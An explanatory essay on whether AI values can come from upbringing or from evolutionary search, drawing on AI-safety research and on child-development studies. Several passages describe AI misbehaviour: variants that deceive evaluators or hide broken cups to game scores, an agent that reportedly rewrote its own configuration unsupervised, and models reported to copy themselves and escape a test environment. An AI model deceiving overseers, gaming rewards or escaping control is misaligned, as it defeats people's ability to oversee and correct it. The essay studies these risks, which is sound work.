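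Byrnes thinks upbringing has some influence, since people from very different cultures have different ideas of a good life. An AI's childhood could matter more than a person's, because an AI might do something irreversible, or rewrite itself, before its early lessons had faded. But he doubts that an AI would need to be raised by a live family. If it learned a thousand times faster than a person, it could fit twenty years of experience into about a week, and thousands of hours of live conversation would take up most of its training time. He suggests that it could learn largely by watching videos of people.

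Engineers would have to supply the drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has built an AI that learns as the cortex does, found it ruthless, and asked him what reward function to write. The builders would need to find the concepts inside the trained network that correspond to human feelings, perhaps with interpretability tools, which let researchers read a network's internal states. They would also have to make sure that the AI uses those concepts when it meets or thinks about people, perhaps with face and speech detectors. Finally, the reward function would have to turn the results into something like sympathy and a wish for approval. Byrnes doesn't think anyone has a full enough model of human emotions to do this with confidence.

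Even working social drives could produce bad behavior. An AI with strong, unrestrained sympathy might forcibly drug everyone into bliss. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent that by making the AI respect what people want, but nobody knows how strong each drive should be. The AI might also extend its sympathy to the wrong things, and either care as little about people as most of us do about bacteria or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

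Another worry is that people may behave well partly because there is always a slim chance of getting caught, while a sufficiently powerful AI could be certain of getting away with things. Byrnes debates this in an imaginary dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist's best point is that some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can manipulate a cartoon character into approving. Byrnes concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but not automatically.

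The most awkward problem for supporters of human teaching is that a caregiver's approval depends on the impression an act makes, whether or not the act is honest. Byrnes therefore expects an AI that wants one particular caregiver's approval to learn to seem honest more easily than it learns to be honest. He would rather have honesty grow out of the AI's own pleasure in understanding things, which might develop into pride in telling the truth. The caregiver would then have a smaller role, even with a machine that had all the right drives.

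Byrnes is also unsure how far an AI's values should be free to change. Fixing some of them permanently rules out moral progress and may leave the AI unable to cope with a very different world, but if its makers fix none, they can't predict what it will want. Gopnik's account of care raises the same difficulty, since it holds that parents should pass on their values and also let their children revise them.

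All this is far from a specification an engineer could follow. Byrnes told one reader that he had strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in a human-level AI, though he had no proof that it couldn't. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people to skip it because his views on social drives had changed so much.

Scientists also disagree about how much of the psychology behind norms is inherited. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects the prevailing theory that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for handling norms, and proposes an account based on cultural evolution. If she is right, engineers may have less to build into an agent, though probably still something. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have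 transmitted norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. Approval can reward only a learner that already wants it or has learned to connect it with something else it wants.

### Turner and Pope's reply

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope draw a more hopeful lesson from the human case. Alignment theorists had long used idealised mathematical agents to study how to design an AI that wants to make as many diamonds as possible. Turner and Pope suggest studying people who care about diamonds instead. Some process inside an ordinary brain led each of these people to care, so an explanation must exist, whereas nobody knows whether the mathematical approach can produce an answer. Turner and Pope think the same reasoning applies to caring about other people.

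They reject the answer that people are kind "because of evolution". Natural selection explains why the human learning process exists, but not how that process produces empathy in a particular child. An engineer needs to know only how it does so. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane without repeating the natural selection that gave birds their wings.

Yudkowsky could accept most of this. In his story, the heroes could have studied the alien ship until they understood how it worked, and he sees no reason why a machine couldn't have the same abilities as a brain. So Turner and Pope show that evolution's long history is a poor reason to give up hope of building the right learning process, but not that a loving home would be enough for a machine without it. One critic compared their argument to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy without explaining how to extract it, and that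 criticism is fair so far.

Other critics doubt that the process by which humans learn kindness would work in a powerful machine, because people are kind mostly to those of similar power and treat animals much worse. Defenders reply that some people, such as vegans, care about far weaker creatures, and that researchers should find out why.

The approach could eventually help researchers tell real care from an imitation. Behaviour alone is a poor guide, as diamonds show. Another critic pointed out that hardly anyone values a diamond for its chemistry, and that people mostly want the status advertisers have attached to it. Someone who watched only the purchases might never notice which of the two the buyers wanted. A researcher who understood how caring develops could look for the same process inside a machine.

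### Viteri's reply

Scott Viteri defends nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023). He argues that, once an AI is capable enough, its training data and procedure matter more than its hardware, learning algorithm or network design. He points out that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will write about it than studying the model's internal connections.

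Viteri also expects capable minds to become alike. Accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal features, such as curve detectors, and he thinks values should converge too, because they are built out of concepts. He expects that octopuses who had invented today's AI would have reasonably human values, since making the chips would have required enormous cooperation. But he doesn't rely on this convergence for safety, because he thinks an AI will become smart before it becomes wise, and may later regret killing people in its youth. He wants alignment researchers to act as good parents to it until it becomes wise.

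Byrnes replied with several counterexamples. In one, a chess program wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It has the same surroundings as a child growing up there, but it learns only chess. In another, engineers copy the brain of a sociopath into a machine and raise it in a loving family. Viteri agreed that this machine would grow up to be a sociopath. He narrowed his claim to say that nurture matters more than nature for every agent at or above some level of competence α.

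Viteri didn't estimate α or define "matters more". Byrnes objected that some very competent people, such as the physicist William Shockley, treat others terribly. As the claim stands, Viteri could answer any such example by setting α a little higher, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against the claim.

Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between nature and nurture. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, while Byrnes counts the reward function as part of an agent's nature. Both could agree that two different networks trained on the same data for the same objective might behave alike, and that changing the objective would change what they learned to pursue. Evidence that data matter more than network design therefore does little to weaken the lever argument, which is about whether anything in the learner makes kindness matter to it.

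Another of Byrnes's examples shows how a learner could respond like a person without caring like one. A child says "I'm hungry" when the child is hungry, but a model trained only to predict what people say will produce the words when people in that situation would usually say them. If engineers gave the model a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal doesn't help predict what other people say. A robot trained this way could apologise for breaking up the jigsaw at the right moment without anything in it registering the family's disappointment as bad. Viteri replied that he had in mind a different kind of training, in which models also act and exchange messages with one another. He predicted that this would make them honest but reported no experiment.

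### Models that already respond to people

Human text is full of people responding to kindness, blame and praise, and a network has to learn those patterns to predict the text well. Thanking or scolding the model can then trigger the responses it has learned. Byrnes himself accepts that language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, and he thinks they acquired it by imitation. So Yudkowsky's claim that kindness would have nothing to act on no longer holds for outward behaviour. Model raising, which teaches through text from the start, depends on these learned responses.

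Pessimists answer that the behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general AI. Whether the pessimists are right matters more as language models become more capable.

Their three complaints need different evidence. "Fake" might mean only that the model feels nothing. That could matter a great deal for other reasons, but a family whose robot always admitted breaking things would have the conduct they wanted. "Brittle" means that the good behaviour fails in unfamiliar situations, and "unstable" means that further training or reflection removes it. Either would be a serious failure of human-compatible values, and behavioural tests could reveal it.

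The comparison with a drunk works best against the first sort of claim. To be drunk, a person needs alcohol in the blood, and no amount of reading supplies that. It is less clear that kindness requires anything beyond a lasting disposition to notice what other people need and act on it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that today's AI systems may already behave fairly well out of strange, inhuman drives, and that this might be good enough for safety. It concedes that such drives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new case.

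Imitation also poses a difficulty, because text describes both people who confess to breaking cups and people who hide the pieces, and a robot could learn to imitate either. If the robot apologises gracefully after the family catches it, the apology is weak evidence of which kind of person it imitates, since both kinds apologise when caught.

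## The cases for and against competitive search

Byrnes thinks a teachable machine would need social drives, and nobody yet knows how to program them. Natural selection produced such drives in people without a designer, so an artificial search using competitive selection might produce them in a machine. But the search might also produce deceptive or violent machines, since natural selection also produced cuckoos, which trick other birds into raising their young, and male lions that kill their rivals' cubs.

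### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) made an especially ambitious proposal for search. Clune wrote that most AI researchers invent one component of intelligence at a time, such as a form of memory or attention, and assume that someone will eventually combine them all. His incomplete list of components runs to dozens, and a component that works well with some of the others may work badly with the rest. He suggested instead building an AI-generating algorithm, a program that would find as much of the design as possible by itself. It would search for the architecture of the agent's neural network, the network's learning algorithm, and environments to learn in.

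Clune had two main reasons to think this could work. One was that learned designs have tended to replace handmade ones. Computer vision researchers first tried to program sight directly. Then they designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let the program learn the whole system, which worked better. His other reason was evolution, a very simple process that led from the first replicators to the human mind. Clune therefore calls his approach the only one we know for certain can work. But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how to get a similar result without a planet-sized computer.

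Clune favours creating the environments through open-ended search. The program copies an existing environment, such as an obstacle course, and changes it slightly. It keeps the new version only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, and then trains a copy of the best agent in it. He expects general intelligence to emerge eventually as the solution to one of these environments.

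Such a search can find things that no person would think of. Clune and his colleagues trained one network to generate training images for another. The images were unrecognisable to people, yet the second network learned to read handwritten digits from them four times faster than from real examples. But a person looking at the images couldn't have told what they taught, which would be a serious problem if the lesson were about how to treat people.

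Clune also expects AI-generating algorithms to produce a much wider variety of minds than human designers would, and even alien cultures, and he looks forward to studying them. That variety would be less welcome to a developer who wanted human-compatible values, especially since Clune thinks people probably wouldn't understand how the resulting machines worked.

### How selection can favour kindness

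Evolution did produce kind people, at least some of the time. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolved AIs would probably be selfish, but he also describes several ways in which selection can favour helping others:

- Direct reciprocity: an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour. This requires them to meet repeatedly.
- Indirect reciprocity: an animal that helps others gets a good reputation, and others help it in turn.
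- Kin selection: an animal helps its relatives, which are likely to carry the same genes. Selection favours this when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the cost to the helper.
- Group selection: groups whose members cooperate do better than groups whose members don't.

Cooperation has served people very well. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a person, pound for pound, but people who plan and work together in groups are apex predators.

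A supporter of search could try to recreate these conditions. If agents had to deal with the same people repeatedly, had reputations, and lost business when they mistreated anyone, considerate agents would leave more copies. Human evolution produced children who learn norms from the people around them, so a search could also look for a good pupil and leave the rest to teachers, much as Turing proposed.

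Nobody knows how often such a search would succeed. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying the history of life from the start. Gould thought that human-level intelligence probably wouldn't appear a second time, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Human sympathy might also be an accident that a replay wouldn't repeat.

### Breeding for tameness

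People can breed for kindness instead of waiting for it to evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare developing AI to domesticating animals. Biologists usually consider a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

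Even ruthless competition doesn't automatically produce aggressive winners. Breeders of many kinds of dog, for example, wanted meekness and obedience, so they killed dogs that attacked people, or didn't let them breed. AI developers likewise decide which systems to build on and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and copying itself.

Boudry and Friederich also think AI development differs from natural selection in how new variants arise. Engineers often make large changes for reasons they understand, and companies borrow ideas from their rivals. In evolution, changes are mostly small, random and passed from parent to offspring.

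The result therefore depends on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill, so Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". In the tidying robot example, the engineers could add a test in which a cup breaks and discard every variant that hides the pieces. This would select for honesty, or at least for whatever behavior passes the test.

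### Creativity and control

The designer of an open-ended search often doesn't know what it will find, which is the reason for running it. A dog breeder, by contrast, has a fairly good idea of what the dog should be like. Ecoffet and colleagues see a tension in open-ended search between creativity and control. The designer rewards something other than the desired result and guesses that the result will turn up along the way. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many ways to achieve them. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

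In one thought experiment, two societies want the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever they like and share everything they find, which might include better biological weapons. In the second, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share. The second society is less likely to invent the weapons, but also less likely to get the technology.

Biology has examples of both success and failure. People turned wolves into friendly dogs, and bred foxes for tameness in only thirty generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia did great damage without solving the intended problem. One difference is that breeders chose which dogs and foxes had offspring, while the bees and toads bred on their own.

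Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to find out how predictable an artificial search is. Researchers would run the search for a while, split it into several copies, and continue each with different random numbers. If the copies produced agents that behaved similarly, a designer could have some confidence about what the next run would produce.

Sheth and colleagues also worry that nobody specifies an open-ended system's values as an objective. The values emerge from the whole process and can change as it continues. Suppose an observer at time t judges that the system's output at a later time u will be acceptable, meaning that its expected misalignment is at most a tolerance ε. The judgment fails as a guarantee if expected misalignment exceeds ε at a still later time v. They acknowledge that the definition of open-endedness alone doesn't imply such a failure. A system could in principle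 keep producing new things forever without any of them being harmful.

They give the real example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly set up a nightly task to add new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. This didn't involve competition among variants, and an agent raised by people could do the same if it had access to its own instructions. Gopnik even wants children to revise the values they learn. The example is therefore better evidence against letting agents rewrite themselves unsupervised than against search.

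### Why selection might favour selfishness

Hendrycks predicts, more specifically, that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. He argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects companies to use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

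His main example is a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the second instruction can do everything an agent with the first can, and can also break the law when that would help. It will therefore tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. AI generations could also be very short, so millions might pass within a human lifetime.

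A small advantage is enough for dishonest variants to take over a population. Suppose half the variants in the tidying tournament hide broken cups, and the time they save lets each leave 1.1 copies for every copy an honest variant leaves. Hiders then make up 52 per cent of the population after one round, 87 per cent after twenty, and more than 99 per cent after fifty.

The Price equation gives the general rule. In the version that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives, the average of any trait z changes from one generation to the next by

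Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + E[z′ − z]

Here f is a candidate's fitness, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and z′ is the expected value of the trait among the candidate's offspring. The first term is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more copies, whether or not anyone wanted the trait. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It can reverse the first term's effect if copying tends to remove the trait.

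Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms that made people cooperative would make AIs cooperate with us. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer, and he points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another. We are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Group selection would favour all-AI groups once people no longer contributed anything. He sees more hope in incentives, in institutions that let cooperators band together against exploiters, and in consciences, by which he means internalised norms. Supporters of teaching are trying to produce such norms.

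Human control over copying might not be enough to prevent deception. Harris models a future in which AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one's descendants get. Possible programs form an endless branching tree, because each generation designs new programs and never returns to old ones. Without further assumptions, fitness can fall towards zero, since a program may design successors worse than itself. Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, which makes the population concentrate on the highest fitness it can reach. If usefulness and the ability to deceive human evaluators both add to fitness, the population ends up with both.

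Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. That would remove the reward for fooling a human judge but would not eliminate reward hacking. The score for a clean floor was also objective, yet it rewarded robots for pushing the pieces of a cup under the sofa. The model also leaves out AIs that communicate with one another or adapt to what people do, so it is more a first step than a forecast.

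### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published an influential version of the evolutionary worry, *Evolvable AI*, in *PNAS*. They distinguish breeder selection, in which humans set the criteria and control which systems are copied, from ecosystem selection, in which systems survive and spread in an open environment without any human deciding which are copied. They argue that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

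Müller and colleagues don't think breeding is safe either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. Imperfect control over reproduction also selects most strongly for whatever evades that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An evolving system can be dangerous without being intelligent, since the rabies virus has no brain but manipulates mammals. Müller and colleagues therefore want complete, centralized control over the copying of AI systems.

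In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that ecosystem selection would be dangerous but doesn't think it is close. Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that evolves coding agents, a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its agents reproduce largely according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. He also denies that AI escapes its breeders' control when many companies and hobbyists modify it. He compares this to dog breeding, in which thousands of people worked without a central plan and produced many kinds of dog because they wanted different things.

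Boudry also points out that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that ability alone doesn't create a wish to escape. But a chess program can only make chess moves and has no information about the people who select it, unlike an agent that runs a business and reads its developers' email.

Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text because people wrote such text, and that companies respond by training it out. Deception would then lower a model's fitness. The tidying tournament gives an idea of how good the companies' detection would have to be. If hiders leave 1.1 copies for every copy an honest variant leaves, hiding will die out as long as inspectors catch and discard more than one hider in eleven each round, which seems quite achievable. But inspection also favors variants that hide the pieces where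 inspectors don't look, so the proportion caught may fall over time.

In July 2026, *PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's argument along with a response. In that response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also describe how breeding could turn into an ecosystem. A system that deceives people could gain the means to copy itself, and if its copies varied and passed on their differences, they could evolve without anyone selecting them. AI systems have already copied themselves without being told to, and have done so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution didn't cause this copying, but want regulation before the remaining steps happen.

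Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged only outward behaviour, and that for thousands of years they knew nothing about genetics. He adds that a deployed language model has no interests that deception could serve, because how well it deceives people doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be. He also objects to the appeal to precaution, since refusing a technology does harm too. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

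A dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for and pretend to have it, but an advanced AI might. The comparison with dogs leaves this out, although Boudry had discussed it before. Boudry and Friederich call this objection potentially circular, because an AI would pretend to be tame only if it were already selfish. Harris's model suggests that the objection need not be circular, because a deceptive design can spread without a selfish motive as long as it scores better than its rivals and some line of descent leads to it.

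Readers of Boudry's essay also objected to his claim that AI systems would sit there until the end of time if nobody asked them for anything. One replied that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and another cited OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape makes the boundary between selection by a breeder and selection in an ecosystem look less secure, although it isn't evolution in the wild, since nothing has to reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators will have trouble using the distinction until someone can measure how close a system is to evolving by itself.

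If AI went feral, Boudry would expect a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they feed on. He concedes that humans are an exception, because our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. This exception is awkward for his argument because greater intelligence made those extinctions possible. Boudry answers that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones, which makes the outcome depend on how well people have bred the tame ones.

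### What evolution got from people

Both sides can appeal to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced humans who use contraception. Evolution had no intended outcome, but this result may indicate that a long search that rewards one thing can produce agents that pursue another.

On one reading, evolution's search failed, because people came to want things that usually led to descendants, such as sex and food, rather than descendants above all else. Once people could have sex without having children, many did. Sheth and colleagues use the taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors, as a similar example. Ecoffet and colleagues note that obesity and drug addiction kill more people in rich countries than starvation does. A search for helpful robots might likewise produce robots that want something else that coincided with helpfulness during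 the tests. More testing in the old environment wouldn't have exposed the problem in people, because sex and reproduction went together there.

On the other reading, evolution largely succeeded. People and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of all mammals by mass, according to Boudry and Friederich. Most people still want sex, a great many want children, and parents make large sacrifices for their children. Some people use contraception to have children later, or to have fewer and look after them better. The imperfect drives that evolution produced worked for nearly all of human history. Engineers can also anticipate new situations and retrain their systems, whereas evolution had no way to anticipate the pill or correct people's desires in response to it.

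Someone who judges success by the number of descendants sees a success so far, while someone who judges it by motives sees a creature that never adopted the goal. For an AI that goes on doing familiar work, the number of descendants may be the more useful guide, since it suggests that imperfect drives can produce good results for a long time. Motives matter more for an AI that keeps gaining new abilities, because each one may let it satisfy its own drives without serving its makers' goals, as contraception let people have sex without reproducing. Success in descendants may not last either, since birth rates in many countries are now too low to maintain the population.

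Ecoffet and colleagues think people should be glad that they depart from evolution's incentives, because love, justice and creativity would have disappeared if people had ruthlessly maximised reproduction. But people who build AI would be in evolution's position. An AI that departed from its training might do something wonderful, or might decide to disregard human welfare. Hendrycks identifies three assumptions behind the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good to us: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI that knows them will act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet the future on all three being true.

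The human case also combines search with teaching. Natural selection shaped the brains that children are born with, and then other people taught the children. The good and bad in adult values can therefore be attributed only partly to evolution, and how much depends on the influence of teaching.

### Four points of disagreement

The arguments for teaching and for search come down to four disagreements that evidence could help settle.

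One disagreement is about how much a learner's built-in drives matter. Yudkowsky and Byrnes think a learner without the right drives will not become kind, however well people treat it. Viteri thinks what a capable learner experiences matters more than how it was built. Clune would use a search to find the learning machinery, which might or might not include anything like sympathy. Comparing different learners with the same upbringing would help show how much the starting point matters.

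People also disagree about what learners take from their teachers. Gopnik and Minai expect a well-raised learner to adopt its teachers' values as its own. Byrnes expects that a machine that wants a caregiver's approval will learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. Selecting variants for tameness has the same problem, since a variant only has to look tame to be copied. Useful evidence would come from watching learners when they think nobody can see them.

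Researchers disagree about what search favours. Hendrycks expects selfishness, while Boudry and Friederich expect whatever the breeders select for. Müller and colleagues expect that selecting for intelligence will also make the candidates increasingly able to escape. These predictions differ most when people control the copying but can't see everything the candidates do, so experiments under those conditions would be the most informative.

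The last disagreement is about whether taught values last. Minai, and Aydin and colleagues, think that values an agent learns early, alongside its abilities, will be hard to remove. Byrnes thinks an agent that keeps learning will drift towards whatever its own rewards favour. A developer could test which view is right about a particular robot by teaching it to admit when it breaks something, rewarding it only for clean floors for several months, and then checking whether it still admits breakages.

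## How far upbringing shapes values in children and other animals

Most children get their genes and their upbringing from the same people. If kind parents have a kind child, the child may have learned kindness, inherited it, or both, so researchers can learn little from ordinary families about how much a learner's inborn traits matter. They look instead for cases where genes and upbringing come from different sources, such as children who grow up with adoptive parents, or wolf puppies that people bottle-feed and sleep beside.

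These studies usually measure proxies for values, such as aggression, lack of guilt, or willingness to pick up something a stranger has dropped, and they often rely on a mother's report. No study has randomly assigned children to families and checked decades later how they behave when alone. The closest is an experiment that began in Romania in 2001.

### The Bucharest experiment

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is still the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines nearly twenty years of its results. The researchers screened 187 children between 6 and 31 months old in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew lots to assign half of the other 136 to foster families and half to the usual care. Bucharest had very little foster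 care at the time, so the researchers recruited 56 families themselves. Social workers helped the foster parents understand each child's behaviour and encouraged them to make a psychological commitment to the child. No child stayed in an institution because of the study.

The researchers tested the children repeatedly until they were 16 to 18. The table shows the average difference between the groups over all those ages, in standard deviations. For the symptoms, a negative number means the fostered children did better.

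| Outcome | Effect of assignment to foster care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Reactive attachment disorder (rarely seeking comfort from anyone) | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement (going off readily with strangers) | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Internalizing problems, such as anxiety | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
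| Externalizing problems, such as aggression | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| Attention deficit and hyperactivity | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |

Externalizing problems, which include aggression and rule-breaking, come closest to a measure of values. Across all ages, foster care's effect on these problems could have been due to chance. But the effect was close to zero in early childhood and moderate in adolescence, so someone who tested the children only at age three would have concluded that foster care did nothing for their conduct. A developer who tests a robot only at the end of its upbringing could similarly miss a benefit or harm that appears later.

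These figures may understate the effect of family care because they count all children in the group they were randomly assigned to, wherever they lived later. By age 18, all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved to families, while 37 of the 65 fostered children had left their original foster family by the last assessment. The figures may also overstate the effect, because caregivers supplied many of the ratings and a foster parent may describe a child more generously than an institution's staff would.

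*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) covers traits such as low empathy and little remorse, which are an early sign of possible psychopathy. The researchers assessed 95 of the children from institutions at almost 13, along with 50 who had never lived in one. The children from institutions were more callous on average. Among the boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those who got the usual care. Caregivers' responsiveness to the boys' distress, but not their warmth, statistically accounted for this effect.

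The review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports no significant difference in average callousness scores between the foster-care and usual-care groups when boys and girls were taken together. But children in usual care were 7.20 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness. Foster care may therefore have prevented extreme cases without doing much for the typical child. Few of the 95 children can have scored above the cut-off, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

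Even so, the finding casts some doubt on the idea that no loving family could have helped a sociopath. If callous people have weak social drives, as Byrnes suspects, the strength of those drives seems to depend partly on early care, at least in boys. An engineer who wanted to copy the drives might also have to copy how they develop.

These findings are much weaker evidence about machines. Children's development depends on care, but a robot that nobody comforts loses nothing unless engineers have given it some state, like distress, that comfort relieves. The trial also compared supportive families with institutions that had too few caregivers, so it doesn't show whether superb parents raise better people than ordinary ones do. A developer might take it as a warning about depriving a learner of care it needs.

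### Birth parents and adoptive parents

When a child is adopted soon after birth, one set of parents supplies its genes and another raises it. *Can Positive Parental Reinforcement Counter Genetic Risk for Callous-Unemotional Behavior?* (Viding and Pingault, 2016) discusses a study by Hyde and colleagues of 561 adopted children, most of whom joined their new families within days of birth. The birth mothers reported on their own history of severe antisocial behaviour. When each child was 18 months old, researchers filmed the adoptive mother and child tidying up together for three minutes. For part of the sample, they counted how often the mother said things like "good job". When the children were 27 months old, their adoptive mothers described their behaviour.

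Among adopted children, a birth mother's antisocial history predicted more callous behaviour (a standardised coefficient of 0.16), and praise from the adoptive mother predicted less (−0.19). The birth mother's history was a stronger predictor when the adoptive mother praised the child little (0.24), and it predicted almost nothing when she praised the child a lot (0.01).

These effects are small. A coefficient of 0.19 means that a mother who praises one standard deviation more than average has a child about a fifth of a standard deviation less callous. The study was also observational, and considerate toddlers give their parents more to praise. Hyde and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for how callous the child already was at 18 months, and the association remained. Adoptive parents also tend to be motivated and well off. Finally, a benefit at age two may be gone by twelve.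 Viding and Pingault note that, in other research, environmental influences on conduct problems tend to be short-lived, while genetic influences shape how the problems develop over the years.

The review *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* summarises a much larger and longer study by Kendler and colleagues, which used official records of criminal convictions for 18,070 adoptees. An adoptee's odds of a conviction were about 1.5 times as high if biological relatives they had never lived with had shown criminal behaviour, and 1.3 to 1.4 times as high if their adoptive family had. Inherited risk and upbringing therefore had effects of similar size. Unlike Hyde and colleagues, Kendler and colleagues found no sign that the home changed how much the inherited risk mattered.

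The adoption studies are evidence that a good home matters but doesn't overcome a bad endowment in every child. They suggest that a family could make up for some flaws in the program the tidying robot arrived with. But "good job" works on toddlers because nearly all toddlers like hearing it. The children in these studies ranged from somewhat fearless or unempathetic to easy, and a machine indifferent to praise would fall far outside that range.

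### What heritability measures

Twin studies put a number on the influence of genes, and people often misread it. Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in a particular population, that goes with differences in their genes:

h² = Var(genetic) / Var(total)

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If genes matter for a trait, identical twins should resemble each other more. In the simplest version of the method, r(MZ) is the correlation between identical twins and r(DZ) the correlation between fraternal twins. Then

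- h² = 2 × (r(MZ) − r(DZ)), the genetic share;
- c² = 2 × r(DZ) − r(MZ), the share of the environment that siblings have in common, such as their parents' general style of child-rearing;
- e² = 1 − r(MZ), the share of everything that differs between twins, such as an illness or a chance friendship, together with errors of measurement.

Suppose the correlation for kindness is 0.7 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. Genes then account for 60 per cent of the differences in kindness, the shared environment for 10 per cent and everything else for 30 per cent. The calculation assumes, among other things, that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect kindness.

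Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The prosocial personality and its facets*, asked the mothers of 183 pairs of seven-year-old twins about sharing, helping, kindness and concern for others. Children who were high in one of these traits tended to be high in the others, and genes explained 69 per cent of the differences between children in this shared tendency. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings of callousness in 8,958 pairs of twins from age 7 to 16. Genes also explained 76.5 per cent of the differences in how callous children were at age 7, but 43.6 per cent of the differences in how their callousness changed afterwards.

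The source of the ratings may matter a great deal. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* contrasts estimates of 60 to 69 per cent from parents' reports with an experiment in which children aged seven to nine could make up for someone else's bad treatment. The experiment found no significant influence of either genes or shared environment. The task captures only one situation, while parents have seen their children in many, so the task's result is bound to be noisier. But a mother who thinks of her identical twins as a pair may rate them as more alike than they are.

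The finding that most challenges supporters of teaching is that growing up with the same parents apparently does little to make siblings equally kind. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, a study of South Korean twins, reports that by adulthood about half the differences in altruism and empathy are genetic, and that most of the remainder comes from experiences siblings don't share. Gopnik's five siblings turned out very unlike her and one another, which is consistent with twin research.

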